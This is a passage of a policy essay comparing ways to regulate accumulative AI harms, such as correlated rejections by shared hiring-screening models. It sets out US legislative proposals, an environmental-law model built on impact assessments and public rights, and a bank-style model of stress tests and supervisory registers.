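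American laws therefore cover everyday harm, but usually only when it has an identifiable victim, such as the person in a deepfake. Laws about catastrophe cover large harm when it comes from one event. A harm that is large in total but small or invisible in each case can fall outside both kinds of law. Colorado's AI Act came closer to covering such harm, with a duty of care, a ban on algorithmic discrimination and compulsory impact assessments. MacCleery (2026) wrote in *America's AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis* that all three were removed after heavy lobbying. Even originally, the law mainly required each company to examine its own systems.

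In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) propose one federal law for catastrophic risks and another for harms to consumers. They would postpone questions about jobs and energy because a narrower programme could win support from both parties. The *AI Accountability Agenda* from Senator Markey's office is broader and includes workers' power, civil rights and the environmental effects of data centres. It covers more of the systemic effects, but this gives opponents more to object to.

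Jacobs's own bill, the Sectoral AI Governance Act, would give existing agencies new tools to enforce existing laws when AI makes the decisions. For example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could require an employer to check a hiring system for discrimination before using it. An agency that received such checks from many employers could also find out which of them used the same model and rejected the same people, but only if it compared the results across employers.

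### The environmental model

Smuha recommends that the EU borrow three mechanisms from environmental law.

The first mechanism Smuha proposes is public oversight, including compulsory impact assessments before a system goes into use. Before designing or buying software to help decide who gets housing benefit, for example, a city government would assess its effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, publish the assessment, and invite comments from anyone interested. If the project went ahead, the city would have to evaluate the software regularly and let independent auditors examine it.

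Her second proposal is a public monitoring body like the European Environment Agency, which publishes independent information about the state of the environment. Smuha admits that the rule of law is harder to measure than an oil spill, but notes that researchers already break it down into parts and compare countries. For benefit decisions, the body could track how often officials overrule the software, how long appeals take and how many succeed.

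The third mechanism gives procedural rights to everyone. Under the Aarhus Convention, people can request environmental information from public authorities without giving a reason, comment on projects, and challenge certain decisions in court. Smuha would extend similar rights to public uses of AI. A resident who had never claimed housing benefit could then go to court if the city had skipped its assessment. This addresses the three obstacles she identifies to individual complaints, because nobody would have to discover, prove or suffer a personal injury.

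In this model, companies and public authorities would hold the original data and disclose some of it, and the monitoring body would combine what they disclosed. Regulators and courts would act, sometimes at the request of a citizen or campaign group. Smuha gives no estimate of the cost, but a large part would be labour. If 10,000 employers each spent three months of one person's time on an assessment, the total would be 2,500 years of work. It would take less work if the few companies that supply the software did most of the assessment, but they know less than each employer about how that employer uses their product. Lawsuits would add delays, which can also hurt people who would have benefited from the system.

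Impact assessments can also miss accumulative harm. Each employer could correctly report that its screening tool has a negligible effect on the labour market, just as each driver could say the same of his car's exhaust. Environmental regulators deal with this partly by requiring developers to consider a project together with others nearby. They also set pollution limits for a whole city's air, measure it, and then decide which sources to restrict. The equivalent for hiring would be a limit on how many qualified applicants may be rejected everywhere they apply, but nobody has agreed on what the limit should be or how to count these applicants.

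### The financial model

Financial regulators faced a similar problem after the 2007–2008 crisis. They had mostly checked whether each bank was sound, but precautions that protect one bank can endanger the rest. Suppose ten banks own the same kind of bond, and each plans to sell if its losses grow. Any one bank could sell safely, but if all ten sell at once, the price collapses and they all lose money.

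Governments responded by adding macroprudential supervision, which covers the financial system as a whole. Supervisors collect data on what banks own and what they owe one another, and use stress tests to estimate how many banks would survive the same imagined recession. They can require banks to hold more capital, especially banks whose failure would do the most damage to others.

An AI regulator could stress-test hiring by sending the same 1,000 qualified but fictional applications to the screening tools of 20 large employers. Suppose each tool wrongly rejects 50 of them. If the tools make independent mistakes, almost certainly no applicant is rejected by all 20 employers, but if the employers all use the same model, 50 are. The regulator could also keep a register of which models hospitals, courts and schools depend on, and require some of these institutions to maintain a backup.

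The supervisor would hold the data and keep most of it confidential, because employers would not want applicants to learn how to beat their tools and a public list of shared weaknesses would help attackers. Outsiders would therefore have less chance to check the supervisor's work than under Smuha's model. The supervisor's power to act would also need careful design. The European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU created in 2010 to monitor the whole financial system, can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot enforce them. Other authorities set binding requirements for banks.

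Running 20,000 test applications through software would be cheap. It would cost more to hire expert staff, agree on which applicants are qualified, keep the data secure and put in place any safeguards the supervisor required. A hospital that has to keep a second model ready pays for protection it hopes not to need, as a bank does when it holds extra capital.

The comparison with banking has limits. Banks need licences, have long reported to supervisors, and measure most of their losses in money. Employers don't need a licence to use screening software, and there is no common unit for measuring a missed interview and a mistaken diagnosis. Bank-style regulation therefore suits dependence on shared models better than it suits lost trust or dependence on a chatbot. It also followed a crisis that did obvious damage. A legislature would find it much harder to notice people whom 20 employers have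 silently rejected, and a supervisor might need legal powers to collect the data that would show those powers were necessary.
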